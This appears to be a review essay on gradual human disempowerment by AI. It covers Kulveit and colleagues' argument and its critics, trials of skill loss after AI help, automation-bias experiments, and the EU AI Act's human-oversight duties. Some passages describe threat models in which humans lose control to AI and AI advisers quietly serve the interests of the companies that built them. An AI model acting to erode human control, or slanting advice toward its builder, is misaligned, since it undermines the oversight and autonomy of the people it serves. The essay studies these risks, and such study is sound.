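*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010 as a partial precedent for gradual loss of control. A single very large sell order, followed by selling from high-speed trading programs, briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the US stock market. Prices recovered in under half an hour. The crash is good evidence that slow automation can cause sudden failures, since traders had automated the market over years and it failed within minutes. It is weaker evidence for a loss of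 control, because US regulators later introduced automatic halts in the trading of individual shares.

*Enfeeblement* is the erosion of people's abilities and agency through overdependence on AI. Grey and Segerie add two effects to the individual feedback loop between reliance and skill. People may lose the ability to recognise bad advice, so they no longer see a reason to stop relying on AI. Institutions also change. When a bank automates its lending, for example, customers lose the loan officer's judgement and a person who could have argued their case. Grey and Segerie suggest that society could eventually dismantle so much of what it needs to function without AI that going back becomes practically impossible.

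They do not say where that point lies, and their main example of lost ability, satellite navigation, concerns a skill most people can do without. Gradual disempowerment could also happen without enfeeblement, since a country's accountants could remain excellent and still not be hired. But enfeeblement would make any loss of influence harder to reverse, because people would have to relearn a task before they could take it back.

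### Property, votes and honest advisers

The most detailed published objection is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It accepts that wages may disappear but denies that everyone would lose power, because people would still own the companies and the land, and the income that once went to workers would go to those owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied AI workers might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

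The critic concedes that this would concentrate wealth and power in few hands. Even if developers solve the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend, all humans could still lose power. The critic roughly guesses that this outcome is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people intend. This is a strong objection to the claim that *everyone* would be disempowered, but people who own almost nothing would lose their influence either way.

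Property may not protect even its owners indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting from a strong position. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in a comment under Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* that few people now regret the aristocracy's decline, and that a peaceful decline in human power might likewise be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats lost power to other people and went on living under laws made by their own society. Their case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if nobody with power were human.

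Voting is the other common safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on a corporate form for AI agents, argues that people would keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and could tax AI-owned wealth and redistribute it. This is true of their legal rights, but it does not answer Kulveit and colleagues' worry that a government might no longer have strong reasons to respect those rights.

The Alignment Forum critic also expects AI to help. The leaders of a few governments and companies could ask truthful, highly capable AI advisers where events were heading. These leaders could reach an agreement because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly, and a slow process would give them time. Kulveit's answer to such hopes is that the adviser may give excellent advice but serve the interests of the powerful company or government that probably built it, and that weaker AI systems will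 already have changed what that institution wants.

Honest advice would not remove the pressure from rivals either, since two leaders can both know that a race is harmful and still fear being the first to stop. The critic tried to make the strongest opposing case and found it more convincing than expected. In that scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries, and the public increasingly prefers AI systems that play down the danger. Truthful advisers are available, but most people ignore them.

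*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that people might never notice a loss of control over culture. Culture shapes what people want, so a change caused by AI would feel to them like a change in their own tastes. This is possible but very difficult to test. If complaints are taken as evidence that people are losing control, and contentment as evidence that they have already lost it, no observation could count against the claim.

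### Past automation and the missing opposition

Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines destroyed many jobs without ending human control because they took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into others. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. They expect AI eventually to choose the sum as well as do it, and to take most of the new jobs that displaced workers might otherwise move into. Their argument depends on a forecast that AI will match people across nearly all mental work. If people keep an advantage in a large part of that work, employers and governments will still need them, and the argument will be much weaker.

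The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accepts that AI may disrupt society but doubts that people would stay so passive. He objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, assumes uninterrupted technical progress and describes only feedback that makes matters worse, leaving out feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, new laws and political movements. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

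Jedlička thinks a realistic account should include several mechanisms. People respond to what they believe AI will do, so fear of losing control could change policy before the technology arrives. He calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity". People may also resist systems that seem to restrict their freedom, a tendency psychologists call *reactance*. The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely. Early choices can also be hard to undo, such as the railway track width that Britain set in its Gauge Act of 1846.

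Jedlička is right that these accounts give opposition too small a role. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and international agreements, but they say little about who would fight for them. But opposition can fail, as it did when the Luddites tried to stop the power loom, and Jedlička says the direct impact of such revolts is often short-lived. Differences between countries could even strengthen the competition that worries Kulveit and colleagues, and early choices that are hard to undo could make dependence last longer. Jedlička also allows that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

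### What would count for or against the argument

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the share of popular culture that people still create. These figures would measure how far AI has replaced people. Most critics also expect a good deal of replacement but disagree about what happens to human influence afterwards, so the figures would not settle the dispute.

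The first test of the argument is whether displaced workers find other work. A lasting fall in labour's share of income, concentrated in the industries that adopted AI most, would support it. A fall across the whole economy would be harder to interpret, because many economists believe labour's share had been slipping since about 2000, well before modern AI. Evidence that wages held up in heavily automated industries, or that workers moved into new jobs at similar pay, would count against the argument.

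A second test is whether governments that depend less on workers' taxes are less responsive to voters. Ireland is an early but imperfect case. In recent years it has drawn more than a quarter of its tax revenue from corporation tax, about half of that from ten large companies, and its elections remain competitive. But those companies employ many people, and Ireland taxes their wages too. It would be a better test if the companies kept paying corporation tax while employing fewer people.

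If a group of countries required human judges, or human approval for military strikes, and kept the rule for a decade while less scrupulous rivals saved money by using AI, that would be good evidence that people can resist competitive pressure together. If governments repeatedly passed such rules and then weakened them to keep up with rivals, Kulveit and colleagues would have the stronger argument.

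The claim that the loss of control would be permanent is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe that a loss will last forever. But people can test whether they can still reverse smaller losses. If shareholders, regulators or voters sometimes take a decision back from an AI system, and the institution keeps working with consequences they accept, they still have some control. If they keep the legal power to do so but back down each time because the disruption would be too great, that would be a serious warning, even if every service was running well.

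## Experiments on what people can do after AI help is taken away

Researchers can test on a small scale whether people still manage after AI help is taken away. They randomly assign volunteers to do a task either with an AI system or, in a control group, without one. Later, everyone takes the same test without AI. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally able at the start, so a large difference in their test results is probably due to the AI.

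If the AI group scores lower than the control group, it may only have improved less, because the control group spent the session practising. To show that people lost a skill, an experiment also needs a comparable test from before they used the AI.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 American adults, in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems, some as simple as 5/6 − 1/3. For the first 12, the AI group had a chatbot beside the problem. The chatbot already had the solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

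The table shows how the two groups did on the final three problems of each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. To exclude people who could not do fractions at all, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost its weakest members while most of the weakest in the AI group stayed, which could have produced part of the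 17-point gap.

Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped anyone who solved none. This removed 41 people from each group. The control group also got a sidebar that showed solutions it had already seen and disappeared before the test, as the chatbot did. The gap in solved problems shrank to six points but remained statistically significant (p = 0.019, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if AI made no difference). The gap in skipped problems was not significant (p = 0.24).

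The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It had the same safeguards and found significant gaps in both measures, though with far fewer people. The evidence that people do worse right after losing AI help is therefore fairly consistent, but there is weaker evidence that they give up more often, since only one of the two better-designed experiments clearly found this.

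### Asking for answers or for hints

Liu and colleagues asked the AI users in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the test problems alone. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. The answer-seekers also skipped more problems than either of the other groups.

People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so these results don't establish that asking for answers caused the harm or that hints are safe. The remaining 12% said they had not used it at all, and they solved 89% of the problems. They had much the same experience as the control group, yet they scored 12 points higher, a gap as large as the answer-seekers' shortfall. People who turn down free answers are presumably more able or more motivated to begin with. The groups had scored about equally on the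 three easy problems at the start, but so short a test could miss such a difference.

### Learning something new with AI

Most adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments had been taught fractions at school, but *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning something new. In the experiment, 52 software engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

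The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The control group learned more even though four of its members never finished the second program. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably useful practice.

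Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Four engineers let it write all the code, finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%. This resembles the pattern for answers and hints. It also has the same weakness, because the engineers chose their own approach and the groups were tiny. The study paid everyone a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged them to delegate.

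In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the people in the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Trials that rely on participants to report whether they used AI may have the same problem.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a milder effect with logic puzzles. Their 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI help, then alone again. A correct puzzle earned one point. Each request for help revealed the position of one object, and the participant lost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point, depending on their group. In the final phase all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had lost 0.1 of a point per request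 took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had no AI and 87 for those who had lost 0.18.

Every group in that trial got faster at placing objects correctly between the first phase and the last, so people with cheap help seem to have learned less rather than lost skill. Wu and colleagues also found that people gained more skill when they spent more of their time working alone before asking for help. How often they asked made no further difference. This finding also depends on people's own choices, but it suggests that people can ask for help often and still learn if they try the problem first.

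In the best-known trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) worked with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' input, and a third with only its usual materials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such research, reports that the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on the later exam by 17%. The hint-giving tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same as the control group's.

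The 17% is relative to the control group's score and amounts to only about five percentage points, whereas Shen and Tamkin's gap was 17 points. To compare trials with different tests, researchers often divide the gap by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores vary. Bastani and colleagues' pupils scored 0.19 SD below the control group, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Shen and Tamkin's engineers scored about 0.74 SD below theirs, but that estimate is very uncertain because the trial had only 52 people.

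### The MIT essay study

A much smaller experiment attracted more public attention. In June 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, before peer review. They had 54 people write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. In a fourth session, former ChatGPT users wrote without it and still showed weaker connectivity than people who had written unaided throughout. The researchers described this as a build-up of "cognitive debt".

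Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, the part of the study relevant to what happens after AI help ends. The former ChatGPT users were also writing their first unaided essay of the study, while the comparison group had already written three, so practice alone might explain the difference. Brain connectivity does not measure how well someone writes, and weak connectivity during AI use may only mean that people were doing less work. People's failure to quote their essays is also unsurprising if ChatGPT wrote the sentences. The study justifies a larger trial but is poor evidence that ChatGPT damages the ability to write.

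### Trials that found no harm or a gain

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result to Bastani and colleagues with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead, and they wrote somewhat better essays without AI.

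The later result is less certain (p = 0.068). The immediate result may be slightly inflated, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test. Dropping everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. But nobody broke the rules in the second test, so cheating there cannot explain why the AI group was still ahead.

Time may explain much of the disagreement between this trial and the ones that found harm. The students had little else to do in the laboratory, so both groups studied for almost the full 35 minutes. The AI group spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin's engineers, by contrast, worked against the clock. At home, students may stop studying earlier when AI saves them time. Contractor and Reyes make this point and do not claim that wider use of AI would raise learning overall. They also cite a study of Chinese secondary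 students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored the same as those students.

Other trials have found similar results. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 more randomised trials that tested students without AI after some had studied with it and others had not. On average, those who had used AI scored 0.19 SD higher. In one of these trials (LearnLM Team, 2026), 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone either used Google's Gemini in its guided learning mode for half their lessons or carried on as usual. After eight weeks the AI classes were 0.26 SD ahead. Other trials from 2026 found almost no effect. Bassner and colleagues gave programming students in Munich ChatGPT, a specially designed tutor or no AI, and all three groups learned about the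 same amount. Franco and colleagues found no clear effect on students learning Esperanto in Nottingham.

The average probably makes AI look somewhat better than it is. It covers only students, so it omits the trials of Shen and Tamkin's engineers and Liu and colleagues' online volunteers, both of which found harm. Many of the trials tested AI inside a planned lesson, while students mostly use it without one. Fan also cites an analysis of AI in mathematics teaching that found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency to publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. Even with a large downward correction, the trials do not support the claim that AI help generally leaves people less able.

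Some workers gain too. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps experts can learn from a good draft because they can already see what makes it good. If the same is true in other professions, AI could widen the gap between people who trained before it arrived and people who are training now.

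### Tutors that withhold the answer

A trial can show whether hints are better than answers if it assigns the type of help at random, unlike comparisons between people who chose for themselves. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four of them, learners steered towards using AI to understand the material did better on later tests, by about 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The largest gain came from Hou and colleagues (2026), who gave some engineering students a structured sequence of prompts to follow. Students who used the same AI without the sequence did hardly better than those with no AI.

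The other two experiments found no such benefit. Students in Munich learned no more from the tutor than from plain ChatGPT. In Nottingham, students given written advice on how to learn with AI pasted in fewer questions but did not score higher on the exam. The Turkish result is also more modest than the practice scores suggest. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes that the tutor there reduced the harm but did not produce a gain over pupils without AI. The same paper cites a university physics trial in which a carefully designed AI tutor beat well-taught classes, at least in the short term.

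Withholding too much help can also backfire. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) with 329 students. Students who received direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only reflection questions. Beginners often did not know what to do with the questions, and students get little from a hint they cannot act on. However, revising is not the same as learning.

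Another approach is for the learner to do the task and the AI to respond, so that the AI adds practice instead of replacing it. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and their skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations, according to Fan. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports preliminary results in which students did better on a course outcome after working through tasks with AI teammates that challenged them to use particular skills.

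An AI tutor that withholds answers works only if people use it. A pupil who wants the answer can open an ordinary chatbot in another window, and the learning modes that AI companies now offer are easy to switch off. For this reason, Liu and colleagues expect such measures to help only slightly. Schools can control which tools pupils use in lessons and can test pupils without AI, but they have much less control over homework.

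### Lost skill, missed learning or less effort

People might do worse after AI help is taken away because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or no longer try as hard. How easily this can be reversed depends heavily on the cause. Someone who has stopped trying can recover as soon as she has a good reason to try, but someone who never learned the skill needs training.

Missed learning is the best explanation for Shen and Tamkin's result. The participants didn't know Trio before the trial, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. Lower effort on the quiz might have played some part, but it would probably have reduced scores about equally on every kind of question. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which the control group had practised most. Wu and colleagues' results with puzzle solvers also fit this explanation. People who had stopped trying would probably have answered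 quickly and made more mistakes, but the group with cheap help was slower and just as accurate.

Liu and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Deskilling is an unlikely explanation, because ten minutes with a chatbot can hardly erase arithmetic learned at school. The AI users may have missed a chance to refresh their memory, or resented going back to hard work. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and more tiring by comparison. The AI users' extra skipping supports this, but it accounts for only about half the gap in solved problems in each experiment. The other half consists of wrong answers, which could come from rusty arithmetic or carelessness.

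Paying people for correct answers may affect how well they do after AI help is taken away. Liu and colleagues paid people the same whether or not they answered correctly, while Wu and colleagues paid a bonus for each solved puzzle and found no loss of accuracy. The tasks were too different for this comparison to settle the question, but a further trial could do so by repeating the fractions experiment and paying half of each group for correct answers on the final test. If the gap disappeared among the people offered a bonus, lower effort would be the likely cause. The trial could also include a third group that spent the first ten minutes watching a film. If the AI users did as well as the film watchers, they would have missed some practice but suffered no further harm.

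None of these trials is good evidence of deskilling. Good evidence would require people who are already competent, a demanding test before they start using AI, and enough time for their skill to fade.

### How long the effects last

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, and say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Shen and Tamkin also gave their quiz straight after the task. A few trials waited longer. The gain that Contractor and Reyes found was still visible a week later. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui (2025) with 120 students, in which those who had studied with unrestricted access to ChatGPT scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test 45 days later.

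Neither result shows what years of daily use would do. The effect could build up, or people could learn to use AI in less harmful ways. Studies without random assignment cover longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and links generative AI to less study time and less knowledge. But much else changed for students in those years, so the study is weaker evidence about the cause than a randomized experiment would be.

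Some of the trials show that relying on AI can slow learning, but they do not also test whether learning less leads people to rely on AI more. To test that, researchers would have to give the AI back after the unaided test and see whether the people who had learned less handed over more of their work. Without that step, the trials cannot show that a small early loss of skill grows into dependence.

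Recovery is just as important and needs a longer trial. After the unaided test, both groups would practise without AI for several days, then take another test. If the AI group caught up within an afternoon, its earlier loss would matter little to an employer who had to switch the system off. If it was still behind after weeks of practice, even brief reliance during training could be harmful. Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Wu and colleagues all stopped at the first unaided test, so their results don't show how quickly people relearn. In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning matters more for giving up AI than the speed of forgetting.

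## Experiments on whether people overrule wrong AI advice

If a loan officer approves whatever the software recommends, the software is making the decisions, even though she still signs the letters. Testing her without AI would not reveal this loss of autonomy, because she may be perfectly able to judge an application herself. The software may be right, so she can agree with it and still keep her autonomy, as long as she would notice and refuse a bad recommendation.

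Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the loan officer turns down a reliable borrower because the software gave him a low score. In an *error of omission*, she misses a problem, such as a forged payslip, because the software did not flag it. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported both errors in a simulated flight task. People with a mostly reliable computer aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its recommendations even when accurate instruments showed that they were wrong.

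Recent experiments mostly measure errors of commission. Researchers mix wrong advice with right advice, without telling participants which is which, and count how often participants follow the wrong advice.

### Puzzles with a sabotaged chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

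In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on each one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. People opened the chat for slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny.

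The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "followed" the wrong advice would probably have made a mistake anyway. Accuracy is a better measure: people solved 45.8% of the puzzles without AI, 71.0% when the available chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If it did harm only when people opened the chat, the drop on those puzzles was about 27 points.

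The experiment also can't distinguish people who never checked the answer from people who checked it and found the explanation convincing. It was reasonable to trust ChatGPT with a short arithmetic puzzle, since nobody had told the participants that it would often be wrong. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. They also propose that AI now acts as a third system of human thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential as the other two. The experiments show that people often adopt a chatbot's answers, but explaining that finding does not require a new theory of the mind.

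Two further experiments, with 485 and 450 people, tested whether circumstances change how people respond to a chatbot's advice. In one, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the other, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows how often people followed the advice after opening the chat, and how many puzzles they solved when the chatbot was unavailable.

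| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Solved without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No time limit or bonus | 93% | 80% | 46% |
| 2. No time limit | 80% | 75% | 47% |
| 2. 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% | 33% |
| 3. No bonus or feedback | 88% | 80% | 42% |
| 3. Bonus and feedback | 92% | 58% | 64% |

Time pressure made people worse at solving the puzzles, so those who rejected the chatbot's answer were less likely to find the right one. Time pressure did not clearly make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

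The bonus and feedback raised the rate at which people overruled wrong advice from 20% to 42%, though people still followed most of it. People also accepted right advice slightly more often, which suggests that they became better at telling right advice from wrong rather than more suspicious of AI. Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback to the same people, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Immediate feedback would be hard to provide in many jobs. For example, an employer who rejects an applicant on a system's advice seldom learns how well that person would have done.

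### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

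People changed their answers in 23% of rounds, but many of those changes were corrections. In the practice rounds, participants identified only about 53% of the aircraft correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The 23% therefore measures how open people were to advice, and only part of it is automation bias.

In a later experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) counted mistakes separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a guide. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that wrong AI advice led the public to switch to the wrong answer in 18% of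 rounds, and the cadets in 8%.

The public's 18% is far below the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, mainly because the studies count different things. Kahn and colleagues counted only people who had first given a different answer, while Shaw and Nave counted everyone whose answer matched the chatbot's. The loss of accuracy is a fairer comparison, and it was similar in both studies, at about 18 percentage points for the public in the aircraft task and 14 for the puzzles.

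Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but they cannot establish this. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets had much higher practice scores (77% compared with 52%). Adjusting for practice scores may not remove all of that difference. The cadets were also less willing to change their answers, whether the advice came from AI or a person. But they changed them nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, which suggests that they weren't simply stubborn.

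### What makes people more likely to disagree

People who are confident in their own ability are harder to sway. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI switched most often, 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least and 16% for people with the most. They think people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, while people who know more understand its limits. The estimate for the most knowledgeable is less certain because few people were in that range. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

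Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. A hospital is therefore probably encouraging automation bias if its doctors have to fill in a form to disagree with the software but can agree with one click.

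People can become less careful when a system has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The total number of mistakes could still fall. If a system is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and its users catch half of those mistakes, 10 remain. If an improved system is wrong in only 2 cases and nobody checks it, 2 remain. But the users no longer contribute to the decisions and may not notice if the system begins to fail.

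Asking people to answer before they see the advice might help, because they can then compare it with their own answer. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, so we can't tell from those experiments whether this made a difference. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this more directly in 2021. They compared several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including having them answer first, and found that these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the AI's explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the methods that reduced this reliance most, so a company might hesitate to build them into a product. Answering first could also make people defend their first answer against good advice.

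### Rejecting good advice

People sometimes make the opposite mistake, known as *algorithm aversion*, and reject advice from a machine that is more reliable than they are. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. Horowitz and Kahn describe accidents in 2003 that killed three people after American Patriot missile crews relied on automated systems that had misidentified friendly aircraft. Telling crews to trust their equipment less can therefore help prevent one kind of error while encouraging the other.

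Kahn and colleagues report that rejecting right advice was much more common than following wrong advice, at about 45% for both cadets and the public. This figure appears to be a share of all the easy rounds with AI advice. It probably exaggerates algorithm aversion because it counts everyone who received right advice and kept their answer, including many who had presumably been right from the start. A better measure would include only people whose first answer was wrong.

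Shaw and Nave cite clearer evidence of aversion from a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people often avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still forecast better than a person. They also cite 2019 work by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, who found that people often preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's. People may trust a machine by default and lose that trust when they see it fail. This would help explain why Shaw and Nave's participants overruled the chatbot more often when they received feedback, since participants without feedback had no direct way to learn that it was unreliable.

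### Passive acceptance and confidence

People who let AI do most of the thinking may also come to trust their own judgement less. In a 2026 study, Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral candidate at Middlesex University in England, had 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada use AI for 10 simulated work tasks, such as planning with incomplete information. According to the American Psychological Association's account of the study, carried by Business News This Week, 58% agreed that AI "did most of the thinking", and they reported less confidence in their own reasoning and less ownership of the ideas. People who changed, challenged or rejected the AI's suggestions reported more confidence and a stronger sense of authorship.

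Baldeo concludes that the problem is passive acceptance rather than AI use itself. She may be right, but this study can't establish that, because participants chose how much of the AI's output to accept. According to The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026), they used AI "as they normally would". People who already doubted their reasoning may have accepted more. PsyPost's *How leaning too heavily on artificial intelligence fuels student burnout* raises the same possibility about a survey of Chinese university students, noting that a student who doubts her reading comprehension might be the first to hand her essay to a program. Experience could also explain the correlation. Someone who has planned many projects can see what is wrong with an AI's plan, and was probably confident before asking for it.

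A trial could test cause and effect by randomly assigning people to either revise the AI's suggestions or accept them, and measuring their confidence before and after. It should also measure how well they reason, because confidence can be misleading. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, confidence was 77% among people with access to the chatbot and 65% among those without it, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. An independent team should run the trial because Baldeo is also chief executive of a company that promoted her findings, according to ID Quotient Advisory Group's (2026) own press release.

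### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI can affect autonomy by changing people's thinking skills and how they form beliefs and make decisions, and that the effects vary with the person and the use. They report automation bias in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and say that evidence of it in work with generative AI has grown since January 2025. In one study they describe, a chatbot that helped people write shifted their own opinions towards the ones it suggested. This threatens autonomy more directly than a wrong answer to a puzzle does, because people may not realise that their views have changed.

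Researchers are much less certain about lasting or wider effects. Few studies have followed people long enough to tell a temporary adjustment from a permanent change. Some researchers fear that weaker judgement will leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, or that many individual losses will add up to harm society. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative". This is fair, since the experiments cover short tasks, often with volunteers who have no special expertise in them. However, lawmakers already rely on people's ability to oversee AI.

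### The legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse their decisions, and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and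 authority.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so nobody can measure how well they work. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may also be blamed for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

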